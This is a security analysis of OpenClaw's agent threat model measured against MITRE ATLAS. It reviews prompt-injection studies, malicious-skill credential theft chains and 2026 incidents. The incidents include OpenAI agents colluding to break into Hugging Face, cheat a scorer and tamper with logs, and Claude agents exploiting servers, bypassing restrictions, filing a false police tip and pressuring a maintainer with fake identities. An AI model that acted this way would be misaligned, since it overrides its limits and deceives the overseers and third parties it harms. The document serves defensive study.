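### Why fixed attacks can understate an attacker

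In a fixed test, the researchers write the attacks in advance and send the same ones to every model. A real attacker can install OpenClaw, try many versions of a message on their own copy, and then send only a version that worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants could read the model's response and revise their attack. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, showed no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

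The 0.5% counts every failed draft. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, which is closer to what a persistent attacker faces. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model an owner uses.

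Fixed tests also become outdated. In the experiments by Li, Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for at most 1% of the attacks in two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the new planting tests, the same models running in OpenClaw failed 64.7% and 62.0% of the time. The filter for successful attacks exaggerates this contrast, but a developer who relied on the older benchmarks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

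The competition also overstates the danger because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger who emails an OpenClaw agent usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on the success of single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

### Injection attempts outside the laboratory

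Estimating how often an owner will suffer an attack also requires knowing how often agents encounter hostile text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

Few of these pages resemble the attacks in the experiments. Many of the instructions call for random numbers or a story, and others are meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal whether a visitor is a bot. Site operators had added about 80% of the instructions. In trials on 13 models, compliance reached 8% when the model received a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

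Google searched other editions of the same web archive. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks.

Both searches would miss an attack in new wording, and neither covers email or private chats. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses the company's monitoring of prompts. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point infers from the payloads' length that indirect injection is growing, because long payloads are more typical of attacks carried in documents and other content. The company sells security products, and its summary omits the number of prompts and customers, so a change in its customers or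 an improved detector could account for part of the rise.

A detection shows only that a detector classed some text as an injection. It doesn't show that an agent read the text, obeyed it, or had a tool that could do harm. A low count is equally weak evidence of safety, because it excludes any attacks the detector missed.

### A low rate and many messages

Suppose an OpenClaw agent reads 200 emails, chat messages and web pages a day, or 73,000 a year. One in 1,000 is hostile, and each hostile one has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition. The chance that any given message leads to a successful attack is then 0.001 × 0.005, or one in 200,000. If the messages are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

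1 − (1 − 0.000005)^73,000 ≈ 31%

The share of hostile messages is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Hostile share | Chance of a success in a year, at 0.5% each | At 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The 2% rate is for emails to Claude Opus 4.6 in *LivePI*. The last row is close to the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections, so an agent that only browses public pages may face little risk of this kind. An agent with a published email address could be closer to the top row, or above it if someone targets its owner.

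Independence means that the result of one hostile message does not help predict the result of the next. It would fail if many of the messages were copies. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their collection, and a model that ignores a template once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, if all 73 hostile messages in the top row were identical and the model treated every copy the same way, the chance for the year would be 0.5% instead of 31%.

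The assumption can also be wrong in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance with the next message, and a message that worked on one agent can go to thousands of others. One success can make later harm more likely, because a planted instruction stays in the agent's files.

### Measured rates and OpenClaw's ratings

OpenClaw's threat model doesn't specify what percentage counts as "High", so no experiment can strictly contradict that rating. The measurements can still test its ranking of the threats.

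| Threat | OpenClaw's rating in February | Measured on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | High likelihood, critical impact | 100% through group chats |
| Indirect prompt injection | High likelihood, high impact | 2–20% through email, 0–20% through a web page |
| Agent configuration tampering | Medium residual risk, likelihood not rated | 54.7–81.3% for planting text in lasting files or skills, in tests selected for success |
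| Memory poisoning | Not among the 22 threats | 57.3–62.5% from planting to later use |

The group-chat attacks count as direct injection because the attacker addresses the agent, although Zhao and colleagues call them indirect. Their results then support the developers' decision to rank direct injection first, but on the basis of its higher success rate rather than greater damage.

The rating for configuration tampering looks too low, because in tests by Li, Hu and colleagues the agent changed the configuration itself after reading outside content.

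A threat's rating should reflect how much damage an attack can do as well as how often it succeeds. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested a variant called KimiClaw and grouped the tests by the attacker's tactic. All 14 reconnaissance tests succeeded, compared with 2 of 14 for credential access. With only 14 tests, the true rate for credential access could be from about 2% to 43%. OpenClaw's developers rate their two reconnaissance threats low and medium and credential harvesting critical, which is reasonable because finding an agent does little damage and stealing its passwords can do a great deal.

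## July to November 2026: the catalogue and the threat model compared after revision

By late November 2026, OpenClaw's developers had rewritten parts of the threat model they published in February, though they still called it version 1.0-draft. The July edition of MITRE ATLAS contains 26 techniques and sub-techniques created since the draft came out. Some of OpenClaw's threats are poorly matched to their ATLAS labels. In only a few of these cases is the better entry a new one, and in most, ATLAS already had it before the draft existed.

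### What OpenClaw changed

The largest changes concern the skill registry, ClawHub. An earlier copy of the threat model, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), describes moderation software that checked a skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths but not its code. Some of its patterns were words such as "malware" and "phishing", which few attackers would put in a skill's name. By November, according to OpenClaw, the software also checked the code for dangerous commands, credential theft and disguised payloads. The developers had also added a language-model review of each new skill and connected VirusTotal's scanner to the publishing process.

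OpenClaw rates the effectiveness of both pattern scanning and the language model's review as "Medium-High". Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest a large difference, since ClawHub's own rules missed most malicious skills and the scanners with a language model missed far fewer. OpenClaw may have improved its patterns since then, but the language model's review is probably the more valuable addition. Like VirusTotal, the review works only if the registry's operator has set it up with an access key.

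The new review also creates a target, because the language model has to read text that an attacker may have written. MITRE cites a Check Point report on an earlier case, in which malware contained a prompt injection meant to evade AI detection. OpenClaw's list doesn't include attacks on the reviewer, unless "moderation pattern bypass" is interpreted broadly enough to cover them.

Other changes affect messages and web pages. The tags that mark outside text as untrusted now have a random part, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake the closing tag. The developers have also built a way to grade how reliably a sender's identity has been checked, but individual channels have not yet fully adopted it.

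The trust boundary diagram now shows commands running in the Docker sandbox by default. OpenClaw's general security documentation lists the host as the default, so owners should check their own settings.

In February the developers declared nothing out of scope. The November version points to a list of report types that OpenClaw does not treat as vulnerabilities. The list includes gateways exposed to the public internet, people who distrust each other but share a gateway, and prompt injections that don't bypass a boundary. An injection by itself shows only that someone can manipulate the model, which the developers already tell owners to assume. A report would presumably qualify if the injection also got past a protection such as the sandbox or an approval prompt.

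This list applies only to bug reports, and direct prompt injection is still a top priority in the threat model. But if the conference page persuaded the agent on Telegram to send out its owner's tax return while approval prompts were off, a report about it would probably be out of scope, because the attack would not have bypassed any protection. The number of vulnerabilities OpenClaw has fixed is therefore a poor guide to how often its users are harmed.

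### What stayed the same

The list still has the same 22 threats, and all 13 ratings in the risk matrix are unchanged. Moderation pattern bypass still has a high likelihood, although the developers now rate their pattern scanning medium-high instead of low. The year's experiments have not changed the matrix either. Configuration tampering, for example, still has no likelihood rating.

Installed skills still run without a sandbox, which OpenClaw lists as a known gap. The Docker sandbox in the diagram is only for the agent's commands. With the VirusTotal work finished, a sandbox for skills is now first on the developers' list of recommendations. They have also yet to add encrypted tokens, limits on messages from each sender and signed updates.

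The table that links threats to ATLAS has the same nine rows as before.

### Fifteen labels that fit badly

Six of the 22 threats have labels that match MITRE's definitions reasonably well: the two reconnaissance threats, direct and indirect injection, and the two threats from malicious skills. A seventh, tool argument injection, has the label for direct injection, which is right only if the attacker addresses the agent. The other 15 share five labels that fit badly or don't exist. The table gives each a closer entry from MITRE's July edition.

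| Threat | OpenClaw's label | Closer ATLAS entry | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing code interception | AI Model Inference API Access | None, unless the attacker deceives the owner (Phishing, AML.T0052) | – |
| AllowFrom spoofing | AI Model Inference API Access | Impersonation (AML.T0073) | April 2025 |
| Token theft | AI Model Inference API Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | October 2023 |
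| Tool enumeration | AI Model Inference API Access | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | September 2025 |
| Session data extraction | AI Model Inference API Access | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | October 2023 |
| Exec approval bypass | Craft Adversarial Data | Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) | January 2026 |
| Moderation pattern bypass | Craft Adversarial Data | Masquerading (AML.T0074) | April 2025 |
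| Content wrapper escape | Craft Adversarial Data | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | October 2023 |
| Agent configuration tampering | Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | September 2025 |
| Data theft via web fetch | Collection (AML.T0009) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | September 2025 |
| Unauthorized message sending | Collection (AML.T0009) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | September 2025 |
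| Credential harvesting | Collection (AML.T0009) | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | September 2025 |
| Unauthorized command execution | Erode AI Model Integrity | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | October 2023 |
| Resource exhaustion | Erode AI Model Integrity | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | May 2021 |
| Reputation damage | Erode AI Model Integrity | External Harms: Reputational Harm (AML.T0048.001) | October 2023 |

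For 13 of the 15, the closer entry dates from before 2026, so the age of the draft is not the main problem. MITRE has since edited many of these entries, though, so some may have been a looser match in February.

An inference API is the interface through which programs send text to a model and receive its answers. MITRE's technique of that name covers attackers with legitimate access to one, which excludes someone who steals a gateway token. Someone who asks an agent about its tools may well have legitimate access, but MITRE has a more precise entry for such questions, with an example almost identical to OpenClaw's. The five threats under this label also need different protections. Encrypting stored tokens, for instance, would not stop a permitted sender from asking about tools.

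Erode AI Model Integrity means degrading a model's performance so that people gradually lose confidence in it. An attacker who wants to run shell commands through an agent, however, needs the model to work well. Resource exhaustion can raise the bill without making the answers worse, and MITRE calls this Cost Harvesting. In March, MITRE divided that technique into sub-techniques, including floods of simple requests and agents pushed into expensive tool calls, the same two routes that OpenClaw describes. In July, it added a mitigation that caps an agent's tool calls, retries and spending. An analyst who started from OpenClaw's label, Erode AI Model Integrity, would have little reason to look for that mitigation.

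Reputation damage closely matches Reputational Harm, but MITRE defines that as harm to organisations. User Harm (AML.T0048.003) fits better when a private owner's agent insults a friend.

MITRE lists Craft Adversarial Data as applying only to predictive AI. Its typical case is an image altered so that a classifier misreads it. MITRE's defences against such inputs include removing noise from them and training the classifier on altered examples. Neither would help OpenClaw recognise a disguised shell command. OpenClaw's approval check compares a command with a list of permitted ones, so there may be no model to fool.

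OpenClaw's threat model labels configuration tampering as Supply Chain Compromise: Data, which covers corrupted datasets and would lead an analyst to check what comes in from suppliers. Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE created four months before OpenClaw's draft, covers the agent's settings files on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers recommend integrity checks on those files, so they understood the threat but mislabelled it.

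The July edition has no technique numbered AML.T0009; its numbering goes from AML.T0008 to AML.T0010. Collection is a tactic, AML.TA0009. OpenClaw gives the tactic's number correctly elsewhere in the same document, so the missing "A" is probably a typo. Three threats therefore have an identifier that matches no entry. One of them, credential harvesting, is among the three threats that OpenClaw rates critical.

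MITRE's data file contains a similar error. The entry on using stolen session cookies links to AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but that identifier belongs to Deploy AI Agent, and the correct one is AML.T0113. A program that looks for nonexistent identifiers could find OpenClaw's mistake but would miss MITRE's, because AML.T0103 exists.

### Seven tactics without a threat

OpenClaw sorts its threats under nine of the sixteen ATLAS tactics. It leaves out Resource Development, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Command and Control.

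Some of these tactics are absent only because of how the developers classified threats. They put token theft under Initial Access and credential harvesting under Collection and Exfiltration, which leaves Credential Access empty, so a reader who checked coverage by tactic would wrongly conclude that they had overlooked credential theft. OpenClaw lists publishing a malicious skill under Persistence, whereas MITRE would put it under Resource Development. Bypassing command approvals could count as Privilege Escalation. Five of OpenClaw's threats have the inference API label, which MITRE's case studies use under AI Model Access, a tactic that OpenClaw's threat model omits.

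Omitting AI Attack Staging is reasonable. That category covers preparations such as testing an attack on a copy of the target, which OpenClaw can hardly prevent because its code is public.

Command and Control and Lateral Movement are more serious gaps. HiddenLayer showed in February that a compromised agent could keep fetching new orders from an attacker's server. OpenClaw's entry for unauthorized command execution covers running a command, but an owner who reads it wouldn't know to look for an agent that has been taking orders for weeks. OpenClaw's chain for stolen credentials ends with the theft, so it leaves out Lateral Movement, where the attacker uses the agent's Slack token or email password to get into other systems.

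### The skill-theft chain with July's labels

In that chain, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past moderation and harvests credentials. OpenClaw labels these three steps, in order, as a compromise of AI software, adversarial data and the technique that doesn't exist. July's entries allow a more detailed version. The defences in the last column come from MITRE's mitigation descriptions and OpenClaw's recommendations.

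| Step | July entry | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the skill | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002) | Checks on publishers |
| The skill passes as harmless | Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Scanning and review |
| The owner installs it | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Review before installation |
| The agent uses it | User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Approval for risky actions |
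| Its hidden code runs | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | Sandbox for the skill |
| The code reads passwords | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Passwords kept out of the skill's reach |
| The passwords leave the computer | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Limits on outgoing connections |

The last row is not in OpenClaw's version. A thief gains little from passwords that never leave the computer, so blocking their transmission is a separate chance to stop the attack. The choice of label for this row affects the defence. If the skill gets the agent to send the passwords with its message tool, a list of permitted recipients could stop it. If the skill's code opens its own internet connection, that list won't help, and the owner would need a sandbox with restricted network access. The older entry Exfiltration via Cyber Means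 (AML.T0025) may be more accurate in that case.

The credentials row combines two threats that OpenClaw lists separately, token theft and credential harvesting. Both exploit secrets kept in files that other programs can read. OpenClaw recommends encryption only for token theft. MITRE's entry mentions secret managers and encrypted vaults, which would seem to help with both. But encryption alone would do little against a malicious skill, because the agent must be able to decrypt its own passwords and the skill runs with the agent's privileges. Giving each skill only the credentials it needs would be safer. OpenClaw's entry for credential harvesting recommends "credential isolation", but its list of priorities omits this in both the earlier copy and the November one.

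Relabelling doesn't change the most important defence, a sandbox around the skill, which OpenClaw's developers had recommended in February with the old labels.

### Do the labels matter in a living draft?

Better labels may therefore not have made OpenClaw any safer. The developers organise their work by their own threat numbers, and each recommendation lists the threats it addresses. A developer who opens the entry for token theft will read about stolen tokens, whatever the ATLAS label beside it. With the old labels in place, the developers finished connecting VirusTotal, extended the scanning of skills and built the core of the system for grading sender identity. OpenClaw calls the threat model a living document and invites corrections.

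That is a good defence of the threat model but a weak one of the mapping. If the developers don't need the labels, only outsiders could benefit from them, but the labels mislead outsiders. A company that compared agents by ATLAS identifier would find no sign that OpenClaw's developers had considered data theft through an agent's tools, although they list two such threats. Someone who collected defences by identifier would get advice for image classifiers. The mapping has only nine rows, so correcting it would be a small job.

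### Who sent the message, and whose instructions count

A threat can also lack a good label because ATLAS doesn't contain one. The Cloud Security Alliance's claims in March showed how easily people can be wrong about what ATLAS lacks, so each suspected gap needs checking against the data file.

An attacker could fake the phone number of someone on an owner's list of permitted senders. OpenClaw includes this threat as AllowFrom spoofing, and the closest ATLAS entry is Impersonation. MITRE defines Impersonation as posing as a trusted person or organisation to trick a target into doing something, and its examples involve deceiving people by phishing. In AllowFrom spoofing, the attacker first has to get past software that compares an identifier with a list. No ATLAS technique covers how reliably each messaging channel identifies its users. If the attacker has taken over the permitted sender's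 real account, Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) is a good match.

An attacker may not need to pretend to be the owner. In the group-chat attacks by Zhao and colleagues, OpenClaw's runtime gave the model a stranger's message under the same role as the owner's. An analyst could label the message as direct prompt injection, but that would not record the runtime's failure to track who wrote it. In July MITRE created the entry Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), which includes tampering with the markers that separate roles. That entry doesn't fit either, because nobody had tampered with OpenClaw's markers.

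The other threat with no close entry is conflicting authority. Two partners in a small firm might share an agent, and one might ask it for a client's file that the other had told it to keep private. Both have permission to use the agent. If both mean well, no ATLAS technique applies. If one is malicious, ATLAS covers parts of the threat. Thread poisoning describes one user's message changing how an agent treats others, and LLM Data Leakage includes information from other users. Neither helps decide whose instruction the agent should follow.

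OpenClaw deals with this mainly by putting it out of scope, in effect expecting people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. That is sensible for strangers but less practical for a team that wants one agent in its Slack channel, where members may trust each other with calendar access but not with salary data.

As a mitigation for agents with several users, MITRE recommends permissions based on each person's role. These work only if the agent knows who is asking, because anyone who impersonates another user would get that user's permissions. OpenClaw's new system for grading identities could therefore be a first step towards both addressing spoofing and setting permissions by role, although its developers present it only as a response to spoofing.

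Approval fatigue is a third candidate, and ATLAS covers part of it. MITRE's entry for Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) includes attackers who flood an agent with actions that need human approval. It describes the harm as wasted time and doesn't mention O'Reilly's concern that a tired user would click "Allow" on something dangerous.

### How mappings age

A mapping can become less accurate as MITRE revises the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter present the move to monthly ATLAS releases as a way to publish updates faster, but it also means that mappings need checking more often. Of the 26 techniques and sub-techniques created between OpenClaw's draft and the July edition, 12 are dated 30 March and eight are dated 31 July. The 26 include the entries for poisoned tools and one for taking over a whole computer through an agent running on it. Editions after July may already have filled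 some of the gaps described above.

New entries are easy to find by their creation dates, but changes in meaning are harder to spot. Nearly every older technique in the July edition has a modification date of 27 May 2026 or later, apparently from a bulk edit, so the date doesn't show whether MITRE rewrote a definition or made a routine change. In July MITRE extended AI Agent Tool Invocation to cover agents that open other applications indirectly, for example through a special link, but kept the same identifier. An owner who assessed that technique in June might have checked only the agent's own tools.

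On 28 April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. This affects ATLAS because 14 of the ATLAS tactics link to ATT&CK counterparts. The July edition of ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the old ATT&CK number, so an analyst converting an ATLAS mapping to ATT&CK has to choose between the two new tactics for each threat mapped to it. Judging by the names, disguising a malicious skill would be Stealth and switching off approval prompts would be Defense Impairment. Older ATT&CK mappings have the same problem. Guru and colleagues, for example, found activity under all 14 tactics that then existed, but there are now 15.

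The next version of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, overlaps more with ATLAS. MITRE says the additions include "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew from 222 techniques to 227. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, reports that the new entries cover prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. ATLAS already had entries for both, but the July edition could not link them to ATT&CK because the matching techniques did not exist yet. A company that uses only ATT&CK can now record an attack like the one on the Telegram agent, and two companies may record the same attack in different catalogues.

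MITRE makes it easier to update old ATT&CK mappings by recording which entry replaced a withdrawn one and publishing each release's changes in machine-readable form. Withdrawn entries can also return, as one mobile technique did in October for the first time since version 11. To use this information, an analyst has to know which edition a mapping was based on. OpenClaw's threat model gives its own version number but not the edition of ATLAS its labels come from.

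## July to December 2026: agents cause harm without an outside attacker

Every ATLAS tactic assumes an adversary, so an analyst who works through them considers only what an attacker would want. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed cases in which AI agents broke into computers, deceived people or filed false information without being told to by an attacker. The agents were running in tests or being used internally by a developer. None was a personal agent answering its owner's messages, so only part of this evidence applies to OpenClaw.

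### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

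Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's totals as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

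OpenAI had told the agents to hack the programs in the test, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did it to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. ATLAS sorts actions by goal, so an analyst might have filed the break-in under Collection in July and under Discovery in August, even though the damage to Hugging Face was the same.

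The labels also depend on whose threat model it is. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, and its staff could map the steps by treating the agents as the adversary. OpenAI's position is harder to describe, because its agents did the damage but the company was not attacking anybody. An ATLAS mapping could record what the agents did, but not that they were working on a task their developer had set.

The investigation was short, and the researchers could not query the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. This matters to anyone who relies on an agent's own records. OpenClaw, for example, saves its transcripts on the same computer where, by default, the agent runs its commands, so an agent could presumably alter them. A log is better evidence if the agent has no permission to write to it.

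### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real computers and websites:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

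Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

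According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

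This case most resembles the use of a personal agent, because the task was ordinary web browsing, not hacking. Owners also write lists of things their agents must not do, and they are no more likely than Anthropic to think of everything. The consequences could be worse for an owner, because a false statement from an OpenClaw agent might carry the owner's name or come from the owner's email account, and the police would have reason to believe that the owner had lied.

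### More serious cases in hacking tests

Anthropic considers those actions much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task.

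The set-up error explains why Claude could reach real systems, but not why it continued despite signs that they were real. A threat model would need to include both problems, because whoever runs the test can fix the connection, while the model's developer can change how the model responds to evidence that its instructions are wrong.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 deliberately included an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, according to AISI's account, quoted in Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). If a human attacker did this, it would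 be an attempted supply chain attack with impersonation. ATLAS has entries for both, but it has no way to record that the agent chose this method by itself.

The rate of nine in 43, about 21%, is not a good estimate for an OpenClaw agent, because AISI had set the model a hacking task and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Managing a calendar gives an agent less reason to break into other systems. But the cases do show that a model can go beyond its task without an injection, using legitimate tools and permissions.

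They also show how easily such behaviour can go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Ritika Verma, 2026) argues that developers' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. Most owners of a personal agent have no comparable search and would probably learn of a problem when somebody complained.

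### Nobody checks the whole system

At Hugging Face, agents did harm by cooperating when they should have worked alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate and found that they produced work that was less safe than a single agent's. None of the agents was malicious, and all had the same goal.

In one experiment, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed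 at most 14 treatments, which would leave at least half of the patients with sepsis untreated.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender with two goals that also conflicted, attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The table shows the difference between the team's average safety score and the single agent's. In the first experiment, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

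| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one experiment and the smallest in the other. So even if an owner finds that a model is safe on its own, or in a team on one task, they can't assume that a team will be safe on another task.

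The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested the software and noticed harm less often, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. The programmers tended to keep to their assigned parts.

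The next table shows how much each arrangement improved the sepsis score over the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the team | Left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
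| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it. The specification, written by the manager, seems to have worked differently. It didn't make agents test more, but apparently made their individual decisions more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

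The explanation is plausible for the sepsis task but not proven. The researchers did not control which teams tested their software, so those teams may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts had also been given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support its findings with quotations. In the recommender experiment, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All five models came from Anthropic.

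An OpenClaw agent can divide a job among sub-agents, so a similar problem could arise on one person's computer. Both of Huang's sub-agent threats involve an attacker, so neither would lead an analyst to ask who checks the result when every sub-agent has done what it was told.

### NIST's "control incident"

On 3 December, Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) criticised guidance from the American standards agency NIST. The article is most likely about *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.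 The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

The guidance adds the term "control incident" for harm without an attacker. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies or controls that its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. The policies can be implicit. Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an adversary gave the instruction.

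NIST and its partners distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the break-in at Hugging Face was. In May, the slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) gave NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, in which AI is the victim or target. The October guidance therefore covers a different role for AI, as the source of the incident.

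The new category still leaves some harm out:

| Event | ATLAS tactics | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's web page takes over an OpenClaw agent | Apply | No, an adversary gave the instruction |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Apply if the agents count as the adversary | Yes |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Do not apply | Probably, if the action counts as significant |
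| An agent cancels the wrong bookings, as in MATRA's example | Do not apply | Unclear, as the agent bypassed no control |
| A team builds unsafe sepsis software | Do not apply | Probably not, as the agents kept to their assigned work |

The last two rows cover ordinary mistakes and poor organisation. An analyst who used ATLAS for attacks and the October guidance for everything else could miss both.

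Parnes argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. It tells developers to accept reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them after an incident, but those practices are voluntary and depend on the developer. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only after Anthropic had found it.

### Whether one threat model should cover both

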